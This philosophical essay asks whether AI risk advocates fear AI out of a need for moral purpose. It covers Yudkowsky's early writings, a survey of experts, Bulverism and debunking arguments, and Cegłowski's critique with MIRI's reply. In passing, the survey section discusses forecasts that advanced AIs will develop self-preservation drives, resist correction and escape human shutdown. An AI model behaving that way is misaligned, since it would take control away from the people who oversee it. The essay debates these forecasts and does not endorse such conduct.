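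Outsiders have to guess at advocates' motives, and some do so by ruling out other explanations. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Algorithmic Bridge's *A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters* finds greed an unlikely motive because Sam Altman had no equity in OpenAI, and business interests would not explain why academics signed. It concludes that the most committed signatories are sincere and want an honour "that only religion can provide". In this reading, they hope to be the hosts of a "silicon God" or, failing that, the oracles who foretell a demon.

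He is probably right that they are sincere. But in ruling out other explanations, he overlooks the most ordinary one, that the academics signed because they had thought about the statement and agreed with it. He names nobody because, as he grants, most signatories hold milder views and don't fit his theory. That is considerate, but it means readers can't check the theory against anyone's life.

### The Interim Meaning of Life

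Several of Yudkowsky's teenage posts survive, so readers can follow one advocate's search for a purpose quite closely. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky recalls that at eleven he was nearly a "full-blown atheist" and expected nanotechnology to be his life's work. He first encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. He lost his faith and wanted a mission before he settled on AI, which is the order the explanation requires. However, many clever eleven-year-olds who are still religious also plan to change the world.

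Shullenberger quotes Yudkowsky's phrase "the Interim Meaning of Life" and concludes that Yudkowsky saw superintelligence as the goal itself, not a tool for achieving other things. But when Yudkowsky explained the idea at the time, he described superintelligence as a tool whose first use would be to find out what life is for. On 3 December 1996, when he was seventeen, he replied to a critic on a futurist mailing list under the subject line "Singularity-worship". He wrote that most of our goals serve some greater goal, and that the meaning of life would be a goal that justified itself. He hadn't been able to work out what it was, so he adopted an interim meaning, "Find the Meaning via Singularity".

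This version supports the critics' claim better than the phrase alone does. A boy who had rejected his parents' religion wanted to know the purpose of life and expected to learn it from a being far wiser than himself. He ended the post by asking whether his statement was "now sufficiently atheist for you".

He was not the only one with such feelings. In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) reproduced an exchange with Tim Freeman, who hoped that someone would revive him in the future if he died, but worried that he might come back to a world so advanced that he had nothing to contribute. Freeman wrote that "there is no important difference between being irrelevant and being dead", which clearly expresses a need for purpose. Both men wanted superintelligence to arrive, and they disagreed only about whether to try to make it arrive as soon as possible or to make its arrival as certain as possible.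 Yudkowsky was more certain that superintelligences would be ethical than that the sun would rise the next day.

By 1997 he had an argument that he thought nobody could escape. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), with a warning that he doesn't trust his memory of it. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *D* be how much better it would be to build a superintelligence than not to, if life does have one. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same, and building one makes no difference. The expected gain from building one is then

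*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pD*.

As long as *p* is above zero, the decision depends only on whether *D* is positive. A person who doubts that life has meaning can therefore act as if it does. Humans have failed to discover that meaning, so we should build something clever enough to find it.

The arithmetic is correct, but the young Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that *D* was positive. He thought that any mind able to work out what is right would necessarily do it, so a superintelligence would wipe out humanity only if that was right or if nothing was. He left out the possibility that human lives matter but a superintelligence has no reason to care about them. In that case, *D* could be an arbitrarily large negative number.

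He writes that he was good at refuting people and could have found the gap if he had wanted to. But he asked whether he was allowed to believe ideas he liked and whether he was forced to believe ones he disliked. A wish for meaning can lower the standard of proof in the same way for a welcome conclusion, which in his case was that people should build superintelligence quickly.

In September 1998, Yudkowsky tried to correct for his wishes. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) describes him reading the novelist Vernor Vinge on the singularity. His first thought was "Yes, he's right" and his second was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." By this account the belief came before the purpose, but only by about a second, and people can't reliably remember the order of thoughts that close together. Yudkowsky had since noticed that the new dream was "suspiciously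 malleable to my own desires", because it promised him survival and godlike powers. So he made himself accept that superintelligences might take everyone apart for spare atoms, simply because that was efficient.

Yudkowsky wrote that his dedication stayed about the same whether the chances of these outcomes were 0% or 90%. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked. We would expect such constant dedication from someone who needed the mission more than he needed it to turn out well. Yudkowsky saw it as an advantage because it let him weigh the arguments without worrying about the answer.

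The post also counts against the explanation as critics use it. In 1998 Yudkowsky had a strong need for purpose and knew of the danger, but he wasn't alarmed. He was still sure of his mission a year or so later. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors", and in *The Plan to Singularity* he said that he intended to spend his life making the plan real. Something else had to change before he became afraid. By his own account, he began to hold the idea he liked to the standard he had reserved for ideas he disliked. That account flatters him, and it rests mostly on his own word.

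### Why this cause?

A need for moral purpose doesn't explain why someone would choose AI risk over another cause. Someone who loses a faith and wants a mission could distribute malaria nets, campaign about the climate, join another church or build AI. A critic could reasonably reply that people who need purpose will be drawn to the highest stakes, and that malaria doesn't threaten everyone's survival. I suspect many advocates would admit to feeling some of this attraction.

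But the stakes are just as high for people who hope to build a superintelligence that cures death and fills the galaxy with life. The young Yudkowsky was one of them, and that goal gave him all the purpose he could want. High stakes might explain why someone works on AI instead of malaria, but not why one person wants to build it and another wants to stop it.

A sense of purpose can also result from a belief. A woman who finds out that a factory is poisoning the local reservoir may campaign against it for ten years, make her closest friends that way and feel lost when the factory shuts. That would not show that she believed the water was poisoned because she was lonely.

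Some people who worry about AI recall doubt or discomfort in coming to that view. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik recalls that when he first read Ray Kurzweil, he assumed, as his peers did, that Kurzweil was crazy. In 2006 he began to follow Yudkowsky's institute, but was embarrassed to mention it because the word "Singularity" in its name set off "insanity alarms" in listeners. He then studied machine learning to understand the field better, and in 2007 switched his degree to computer science. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that he came "reluctantly" to think it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor without human help, and that he feels "dwarfed" by the implications.

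Reluctance is weak evidence, because converts of every kind like to report it. C. S. Lewis, for example, said he returned to God as the most reluctant convert in England. Clark is also forecasting what AI will be able to do, not that it will kill us. Tomasik's story is stronger evidence because he describes years of embarrassment, though a person may put up with embarrassment in front of one group to belong to another.

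### A survey of AI experts

These stories can't show how often a need for purpose leads people to fear AI. Writers noticed Torres, Arnold and Yudkowsky because their lives were striking. People who lost a faith and read the same arguments without becoming worried have little reason to write essays about it, so the stories lack a comparison group.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey. Respondents said how well they knew certain technical terms and rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree)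 to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
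| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks are overstated, believe people can switch a bad AI off, and want human-level AI sooner. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to resist and wanted more caution. The safety researchers differed from the academics by only about a third of a point on whether AIs will develop drives of their own, but by more than a point and a half on whether people could turn them off. The second question bears on the fourth premise of the case for AI risk, that people could not stay in control.

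Less worried experts also knew less about the field's ideas. Overall, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, on which the fourth premise rests. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If he is right, people tend to become worried as they learn more, and a need for purpose explains less of their concern.

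But the concern may come before the knowledge, since people who are already worried read about the risks, and safety researchers know these terms because of their jobs. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other.

Field also gave each participant one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings, and the fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was small enough that it could have been chance. Few adults change their minds about human extinction after reading for five minutes, so this result doesn't show that arguments have no effect.

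None of the nine statements concerned religion or a sense of purpose, so we can't learn from the survey whether either affects who becomes worried. Researchers could extend its design to test this by first asking people about lost faith and their need for purpose, then giving everyone the same arguments and seeing whether worry increased more among those with the greater need. They would need many more participants than the 87 who reached the last third of Field's survey, and would have to follow them for months.

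### How people with a mission behave

A mission can also affect how people treat themselves and others, whether or not they are right about AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned against something like this in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant a belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He granted that many people had thought about the risks soberly for years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was posing as the sensible middle while attacking anyone who spoke too plainly. Amodei does have an interest in which views count as moderate, since he runs a company that builds the technology. His advice is still sound, and an advocate could follow it without changing their estimate of the risk.

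The most common harm is probably to the advocates themselves. Someone who believes that everyone's fate depends partly on their work will find it hard to justify a weekend off. People in AI safety describe colleagues who worked at a reckless pace because they expected the world to end soon, and who burned out, some of them after their predicted date had passed. These are anecdotes, and other professions have similar ones. Friendships suffer too. Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think that the other half "is driving humanity extinct".

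Brennan writes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that about six small groups with bizarre beliefs have grown up among rationalists, and that members of two of them believed they were dealing with demons. The most notorious group is the Zizians, whom The Browser's *Rationalist Life* describes as a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists linked to six violent deaths. One member and a Border Patrol agent died in a gun battle in Vermont. Ian Leslie, discussing Brennan's essay in his newsletter, says most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians.

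Half a dozen groups seems like a lot for a community of this size, but one would have to count the cults among, say, yoga teachers or Marxist students to be sure. It is harder to say what part AI played. Brennan has suggested that rationalism attracts people who distrust authority and like to know things that others don't, and such people might have ended up in a strange group anyway. Belief in demons, for example, is not part of the case for AI risk. But a small group that believes it alone can save the world can easily use that belief to justify asking too much of its members, who stop listening to outsiders who might have told them to go home and sleep.

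The attack on Sam Altman's home involved no group of this kind, as far as anyone has reported. Early one morning in April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's San Francisco compound, injuring no one. Police soon arrested a twenty-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside, and prosecutors charged him with thirteen felonies, including attempted murder. In a podcast interview that January, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and his lawyer say he has a history of mental illness.

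AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky, who also condemned it, put some of the blame on accelerationists, while Marc Andreessen blamed the advocates. The advocates' forecast does not imply that violence would help. Killing the head of one company would leave its rivals at work and turn the public against the laws and treaties that most advocates think are the only thing that could help. Critics are therefore mistaken when they suggest, as they sometimes do, that anyone who really believed the forecast would turn to violence, so that the advocates must be either insincere or dangerous. But a frightened young man on his own may not think through these consequences, so people who tell large audiences that everyone is about to die should also tell them, often, not to respond with violence.

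## Why a motive does not show a belief to be false

Suppose the critics are right about every AI risk advocate. Each of them lost a faith, wanted a purpose and found one in the danger of AI. Critics who treat this as a reason to stop worrying rely on something like the following inference:

1. AI risk advocates believe AI is dangerous because they need a moral purpose.
2. Whether people need a moral purpose has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous.
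3. Therefore AI is not dangerous.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false. If the need for purpose is unrelated to whether the danger is real, learning that somebody has that need gives us no evidence for or against the danger. Someone who learns that a weather forecaster drew her prediction of rain out of a hat can no longer rely on it, but still has no new reason to expect sunshine.

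People have often been right for strange reasons. In 1596 the astronomer Johannes Kepler defended Copernicus's view that the planets go round the sun, partly on theological grounds. He thought the sun at the centre, the stars at the edge and the space between them were an image of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. In the same book he argued that God had spaced the planets by nesting the five regular solids, such as the cube, inside one another. He was right about the sun but wrong about the solids, and astronomers had to study the planets, not his piety, to find that out.

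Concluding that a belief is false because of the motive behind it is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin alone. A closely related mistake is the circumstantial ad hominem, which means rejecting an argument because of the arguer's circumstances, such as an employer or a creed. The charge against AI risk advocates often involves both, the first in "You believe this because you lost God" and the second in "you would say that, because you need a mission."

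### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, in *God in the Dock*, a collection of his essays, tells the story of the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises that he never needs to refute anyone again. He can assume that his opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he became so silly. Lewis named the habit "Bulverism" in 1941 and thought it was everywhere. (The father is right about triangles, though he may also have been showing off.)

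Lewis was answering Freudians and Marxists. A Freudian might say that people admire Elizabeth I because they have a mother complex, and a Marxist might say that they value freedom because their class profits from it. Lewis asks whether all thoughts are tainted in this way or only some. If all are, so are Freudianism and Marxism. If only some are, we need a way to tell which. We can't tell by checking whether a belief suits the believer, because some things we would like to be true are true.

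He gives the example of a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a large balance at the bank. Other people can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking the arithmetic. The man's psychology becomes relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, when they may reasonably ask why he made the mistake.

Lewis therefore allows a critic to explain a belief psychologically, but only after showing the error in it. A critic who has found a flaw in the case for AI risk may then ask why intelligent people missed it. In one online exchange among rationalists, someone accused a sceptic of Bulverism for suggesting that science fiction had influenced Yudkowsky. The sceptic replied that he had other reasons for thinking Yudkowsky wrong and had never offered science fiction as one of them, which clears him by Lewis's definition.

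Swoboda and colleagues assessed three popular arguments against worrying about extinction from AI on their merits. They wrote each one out as premises and a conclusion, and deliberately paid little attention to who had made it. According to one of these, the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru's version includes a motive, since she sees the warnings as a diversion by some of the same people who invest heavily in AI companies.

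One premise of the argument is that talk of extinction has increased investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and the rapid development that followed made more people worried. They add that extra investment need not distract anyone, since it could pay for work on both present and future harms. Readers can check each of these points without forming an opinion of Gebru or the investors. If talk of extinction does distract people, that is a drawback of the talk, and the risk may still be real.

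Claims about AI risk are harder to check than the sum in Lewis's example, because experts disagree about how to judge whether a training method will give a superintelligence the right goals. A listener who can't judge the arguments has to decide whom to trust. Motives have some bearing on that decision, but trusting someone less is very different from knowing that they are wrong.

### Freud and James

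Sigmund Freud, whose followers Lewis was criticizing, agreed with him on the main point. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Freud calls religious doctrines illusions because he thinks they fulfil very old and strong wishes, above all the helpless child's wish for a father's protection. He uses "illusion" for a belief that owes a good deal to a wish, and says that such a belief "need not be necessarily false". A poor girl may believe that a prince will come to fetch her, and one might. The alchemists longed to turn other metals into gold, and Freud points out that chemists no longer thought this impossible. Physicists have since done it in tiny quantities. Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung was false, but Freud doesn't count it as an illusion, since nobody had wished for it.

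Freud adds that it would be very nice if there were a benevolent providence, a moral order and a life after death, but it is "very odd" that this is exactly what we would wish for. This is a better argument than the genetic fallacy because it is about coincidence. Our wishes presumably don't affect what the universe is like, so when a belief matches them at every point, they probably explain much of why we hold it.

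Critics of AI risk advocates can't use this argument unchanged, because hardly anyone wishes for human extinction. They would have to say that the advocates wish to be important. That wish matches many advocates' belief that their own work may help to save the world. Freud's suspicion is reasonable for that belief, and an advocate would do well to check it with particular care. But the four premises about AI are not about who will save us, or whether anyone can.

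William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, called the same kind of explanation "medical materialism" in his 1902 book *The Varieties of Religious Experience*. Its supporters dismissed Saint Paul's vision on the road to Damascus as an epileptic discharge and Saint Teresa as a hysteric. James's main example is George Fox, the founder of the Quakers. One winter Fox took off his shoes in a field outside Lichfield, walked into the town on market day and went up and down the streets crying "Wo to the bloody city of Lichfield!" James considered Fox's nervous constitution thoroughly pathological, but he also thought it impossible to overpraise Quakerism.

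James argues that all our states of mind depend on the body. If we knew enough, we could trace the atheist's opinions to the liver as confidently as the Methodist's. So if a bodily cause were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to give up all our beliefs, including scientific ones. Scientists test an opinion by logic and experiment, and don't try to refute it by showing that its author is neurotic. James wanted religious opinions to be treated similarly.

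James applied the same rule to the defence. Even if Saint Teresa's nerves had been perfectly calm, her theology would still have had to be judged on other grounds. The rule also applies to AI risk advocates, some of whom stress that they are cheerful people with full lives who came to their view reluctantly. This may be a good answer to a critic who calls them desperate for meaning, but it doesn't make the four premises any more likely to be true. James noticed that religious people had long treated the origin of a belief as a guarantee of its truth, as when they appealed to revelation or the pope's authority. He thought the medical materialists had turned the same test against them.

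James wanted to judge religious beliefs partly by their effects on the people who hold them. This works less well for a forecast, because the effects of believing it don't change what it predicts. Fear of AI might make one person brave and generous and ruin another's sleep, but neither effect would change how a superintelligence behaves.

### Debunking arguments

Critics can avoid the genetic fallacy if they are content with a weaker conclusion. A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified and leaves open whether it is true. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out the usual form in 2011. It has a causal premise, which gives the explanation of why someone holds the belief, and an epistemic premise, which states that whatever explains the belief does not track the truth. Applied to AI risk, it goes like this:

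- Causal premise: advocates believe AI is dangerous because they need a moral purpose.
- Epistemic premise: a need for moral purpose does not track whether AI is dangerous.
- Conclusion: the advocates' belief is unjustified.

Learning where a belief came from can be a good reason to doubt it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, imagines learning that someone had hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine. She ought to doubt the belief, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine. If the hypnotist had chosen Augusta, she would have had just as much reason for doubt, but the belief would have been true.

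Lewis himself uses a debunking argument later in his essay on Bulverism. He holds that a belief is worthless if mindless causes fully explain it, and he concludes that people who think nature is all there is cannot trust their own reasoning. This goes too far. A pocket calculator's circuits fully explain its answers, but the answers are still correct because somebody designed the circuits to follow arithmetic. A cause discredits a belief only if it would have produced the belief whatever the facts were.

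Most influences on our beliefs are less dramatic than hypnosis. Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning (such as "all bachelors are unmarried") and truths of fact, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

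Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it affected someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly all our beliefs have such influences, so we can't give up every belief that has one. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought we could ignore these influences. If your reasons are good, he suggested, you can count it as luck that your upbringing led you to them. Vavova objects that by the same rule, someone hypnotized into a belief could ignore the hypnosis. She thinks an irrelevant influence matters when learning about it gives you evidence that you have made a mistake.

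White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief, so there is nothing wrong with believing something "because" of something else. The accusation in the title comes from the word "just", which implies that no good reason is involved.

According to Vavova, White thinks irrelevant influences on a belief don't undermine it by themselves. On this view, Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, and his choice of university only draws attention to that disagreement. If White is right, critics of AI risk could set aside advocates' motives and point to the computer scientists who know the arguments and aren't worried. Advocates would find that harder to answer than the claim that their concern fills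 a religious need.

If Vavova is right, psychology might add something to the critics' case, but they would have to show that a need for purpose is more like hypnosis than like going to Oxford. The few life stories they have don't show that.

Even if a motive did cause the belief, that may not be enough to debunk it, because the believer may have other support for it. An advocate who went looking for a mission and found a sound argument is like the engineer who studied a type of bridge because her father died when one fell. To debunk the belief completely, a critic would need to show that the advocate has no good argument for it, which requires examining the arguments, as Lewis recommended.

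A critic can fairly reply that while other engineers can check calculations about a bridge, assessing a long argument about future machines takes judgment, which the need for purpose might also distort. Yudkowsky has admitted that as a young man he went easier on ideas he liked. So an advocate can't answer the charge just by listing arguments he finds convincing.

A debunking argument applies to one believer at a time. If Yudkowsky's need for purpose distorted his judgment, that would be no reason to doubt the judgment of Geoffrey Hinton or the worried academics in Field's survey. Critics would need to show that all these people had the same need, or find another explanation for the beliefs of those who didn't.

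Some philosophers think two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as jurors do in a hard case. An advocate might then accept that a need for purpose made him more inclined to worry about AI, and still call his view reasonable. Vavova answers that people can still break their own standards, and that an irrelevant influence may be a sign that they have. Critics could usefully test for this by checking whether an advocate judges other forecasts by the same standard. If he demands decades of data before he believes any other forecast of catastrophe, but accepts this one because of an argument, he is using two standards and should explain why. The same test applies equally to an accelerationist who calls the forecast of extinction speculative but is certain that AI will cure cancer.

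There are also cases in between, which Yarandi calls "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. Someone learns that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief and has reason to worry, but not enough to justify giving up the belief. Yarandi thinks the person then has a practical reason to address the worry. For an advocate who suspects that he needs the danger to be real, the obvious step is to recheck the argument, preferably with someone eager to find a flaw in it.

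### What a discredited warning is worth

Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of our beliefs come from what other people tell us. Many people have never studied the case for AI risk and know only that some experts are frightened. If they accept that atheism, nihilism and a need for moral purpose drive these experts, they lose the experts' testimony as evidence. Probability theory shows how much that loss should change their belief in the risk.

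Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous before she hears from any advocate. Call the danger *D* and the warning *W*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of danger once she has heard the warning is

P(*D* given *W*) = P(*W* given *D*) × P(*D*) ÷ P(*W*),

where P(*W*) is the overall chance of a warning, whether or not the danger is real.

Suppose the critics are completely right, and the advocates need a mission so badly that they would warn her with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real. Then P(*W*) is 0.9, and the probability of danger is 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, which is 10%, the same as before the warning.

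Suppose instead that the advocates pay attention to the evidence, and would warn her with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. In a hundred possible worlds, ten of them dangerous, they would give a warning in nine of the dangerous worlds and 27 of the ninety safe ones. Nine of the 36 worlds with a warning would be dangerous, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 10% to 25%.

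The table adds two further cases. All four start from 10%.

| Chance of a warning if AI is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is not | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

If the listener had trusted the advocates and then fully accepted the charge, she should lower her estimate from 25% back to 10%. Critics are entitled to ask for that large a change if they can prove their claim about motives. If they can prove only that the advocates are somewhat too eager to warn people, as in the second row, she should stop at 14%.

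She has no reason to go below 10%. That would take witnesses like those in the last row, who are more likely to give a warning when there is no danger. A need for purpose would make people warn us whether or not there was danger, so their warnings would not be evidence against it.

A critic may object that the 10% is too high because the listener has absorbed years of alarming headlines. She should then try to estimate the risk without their influence. If she decided on 1%, a discredited warning would leave her at 1%. But she would need a reason for the lower figure, such as doubt that engineers can build a superintelligence at all, and the advocates' psychology wouldn't give her one.

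The calculation also counts only the fact that advocates gave a warning, and leaves out their arguments. If a listener follows one of them and finds it sound, she should raise her estimate of the risk, even if she thinks the person who made the argument would have warned her whether or not the risk was real.

### The same charge against the other side

A faith is just as easy to find among people who want AI developed quickly. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay in *The Economist*, Farrell describes a "religious schism" among AI engineers, in which one sect worships progress and the other lives in terror of godlike forces. He compares them with the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago. That religion, which was to have Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct the sciences, broke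 up into feuding sects.

Marc Andreessen calls AI risk advocates a cult, but his own *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* can be read as religious. Farrell, too, reads it as a creed, and counts 113 uses of "we believe" in it. Andreessen also lists "patron saints", the first of whom is the online persona of a man who claims to have founded effective accelerationism, a movement that describes itself as a "meta-religion".

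Farrell complains that the two sides' quarrel crowds out practical questions and other people's voices. He doesn't conclude that either side is wrong about what AI will do. He mentions that Yudkowsky is self-taught and wrote a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. A reader objected that these were ad hominem attacks with no bearing on whether Yudkowsky's ideas are valid. The reader is right that these details have no bearing on validity, but Farrell doesn't offer them as a refutation.

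Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that the two camps are like "sects or denominations", and that both "really want to convert us all". Ozy Brennan, who belongs to one of the camps, partly agreed, saying that Lutherans hate other kinds of Lutherans most.

If Farrell and Epstein are right, anyone can apply the inference about AI risk advocates to accelerationists: accelerationists believe AI is not dangerous because they need faith in progress; whether people need such a faith has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous; therefore AI is dangerous. Anyone who accepts both inferences has to conclude that AI is dangerous and that it isn't. All the premises could be true together, so the form of the argument must be at fault.

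Lewis did much the same with his own religion. Critics told him that comfortable parsons had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. He granted this but replied that modern people have every reason to convince themselves that nobody will punish them after death. He called Bulverism a "truly democratic game" because everyone can play it.

People who doubt the danger without being accelerationists can have motives too. Some have money at stake. When Nick Clegg said that AI's existing problems deserve our full attention, he was president of global affairs at Meta, which was building AI and had an interest in how governments regulated it. Many more people have an emotional motive, because it is unpleasant to think that one's children may not grow up, and dismissing the people who say so as cranks is a quick way to feel better. A religious person may trust that God would not let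 that happen.

None of this shows that the doubters are mistaken. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, expects that a superintelligent system would care about our values, including the value we put on not being killed. She is questioning the second premise of the case for AI risk, and advocates would need to answer her even if Meta paid her salary. Advocates who dismiss every sceptic in the industry as someone protecting his shares make the same mistake they complain about in others.

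### Climate scientists

People who warn about climate change have faced almost the same charge. In a 2003 speech in San Francisco, the novelist Michael Crichton called environmentalism "the religion of choice for urban atheists". He said it had an Eden of unspoiled nature, a fall into pollution, a coming judgment day and salvation through sustainability. Other critics say that climate scientists exaggerate the danger to win grants or to control how other people live.

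Crichton's comparison of environmentalism to religion could not show how much the planet would warm, and the ten warmest years on record have all come since he gave the speech. He may still have been right about some environmentalists. A person who has stopped going to church might well find similar satisfaction, and similar guilt, in recycling.

Sceptics who distrusted climate scientists could check the data, which was more useful than speculating about the scientists' motives. One sceptic, the physicist Richard Muller, doubted the quality of the temperature records and set up a group in Berkeley to reanalyse them. Part of the money came from a foundation linked to Charles Koch, whose family business includes oil refineries, so a Bulverist could have dismissed the results in advance. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real, that earlier estimates of it had been about right, and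 that humans were almost entirely the cause.

AI risk advocates can't claim the standing that climate scientists have earned with measurements like these, because nobody can measure a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. That is one reason why arguments about motives fill so much of the debate. But researchers can test whether today's training methods give an AI the goals its makers intended, and whether the AI resists correction. If the tests are run properly, the results should not depend on the researchers' religious beliefs.

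## When motives are a reason for distrust

Most people can't check the case for AI risk themselves. They may find the four premises convincing, then read a rebuttal and find it convincing too. A juror is in a similar position when two engineers disagree about why a roof fell in. She can't redo their calculations, so she reasonably asks who is paying each of them and how often each has been wrong before.

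### Visitors in robes

The best-known argument for judging AI risk advocates in this way comes from a talk that Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave in Zagreb in October 2016. People still share the text, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises it.

Cegłowski has reason to be wary of persuasive people. In his twenties he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night through Vermont's forests. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. He later recognised himself in an essay by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. As a young man, Alexander had read several cranks' alternative histories. He believed each one until he read the rebuttal, and then he believed the rebuttal. Because the histories contradicted one another,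 he concluded that he couldn't trust his own judgment of such things.

Cegłowski asks you to imagine that people in funny robes come to your door and say a UFO will arrive in two years, so everyone must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". If you take the inside view, you judge the claim by its arguments, and you might question them for an hour without finding a flaw. If you take the outside view, you ignore the arguments and consider how similar claims from similar people have usually turned out. You shut the door because they wear beads, live in a remote compound and talk in unison.

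On the inside view, he finds the arguments for AI risk rather silly. He says great intelligence doesn't guarantee control over anyone, since Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and a very complex mind would probably want something more complicated than paperclips. On the outside view, he thinks even people who can't answer the arguments should hesitate to accept them, because of what believing them does to a person.

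One of his reasons is a version of the charge. He says believers imagine they are building an all-powerful, all-knowing being, and that in this way "committed atheists can rationalize their way into the comforts of faith". He counts four ways they think superintelligence could make them immortal, from medical nanotechnology to a backup copy that someone may be keeping if we live in a simulation. He calls this "Religion 2.0" and thinks it explains why the belief is so hard to give up.

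The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered Cegłowski's objections one at a time in its 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.

| Cegłowski's objection | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity: believers multiply vast numbers of future people by tiny probabilities until no other problem matters. | It would be surprising to live at a turning point in history, but people have done so before, for example when they invented agriculture. Enough evidence should be able to convince us. |
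| Megalomania: if a machine may take over the world, clever people feel entitled to take it over first. | Developers should give the first powerful AIs modest tasks, which are easier to get right and less dangerous to get wrong. |
| Strange company: the belief brings others with it, about nanotechnology, uploading and colonising the galaxy. | People can hold one of these beliefs without the rest. If AI does prove hugely important, an accurate forecast will contain some extreme claims. |
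| Religion: the belief appeals to religious instincts. | Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick. People have to look at arguments and results to tell them apart. |
| Heroism: believers think a few lone heroes must save the world. | MIRI wants many more researchers to join, and hopes that in ten years the work will feel like normal research. |
| No experiments: the subject is "string theory for computer programmers". | This is "a huge problem". MIRI tries to state its ideas precisely enough for others to show that they are wrong. |
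| Rewards for craziness: the more outlandish an idea, the more credit its author gets. | Researchers engage more with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues carefully, than with Ray Kurzweil. |
| Imitation: believers scheme and manipulate as they imagine a superintelligence would. | They are probably no worse than other programmers. Nobody should set the budget for nuclear security by how much they admire the temperament of the physicist Leo Szilard. |

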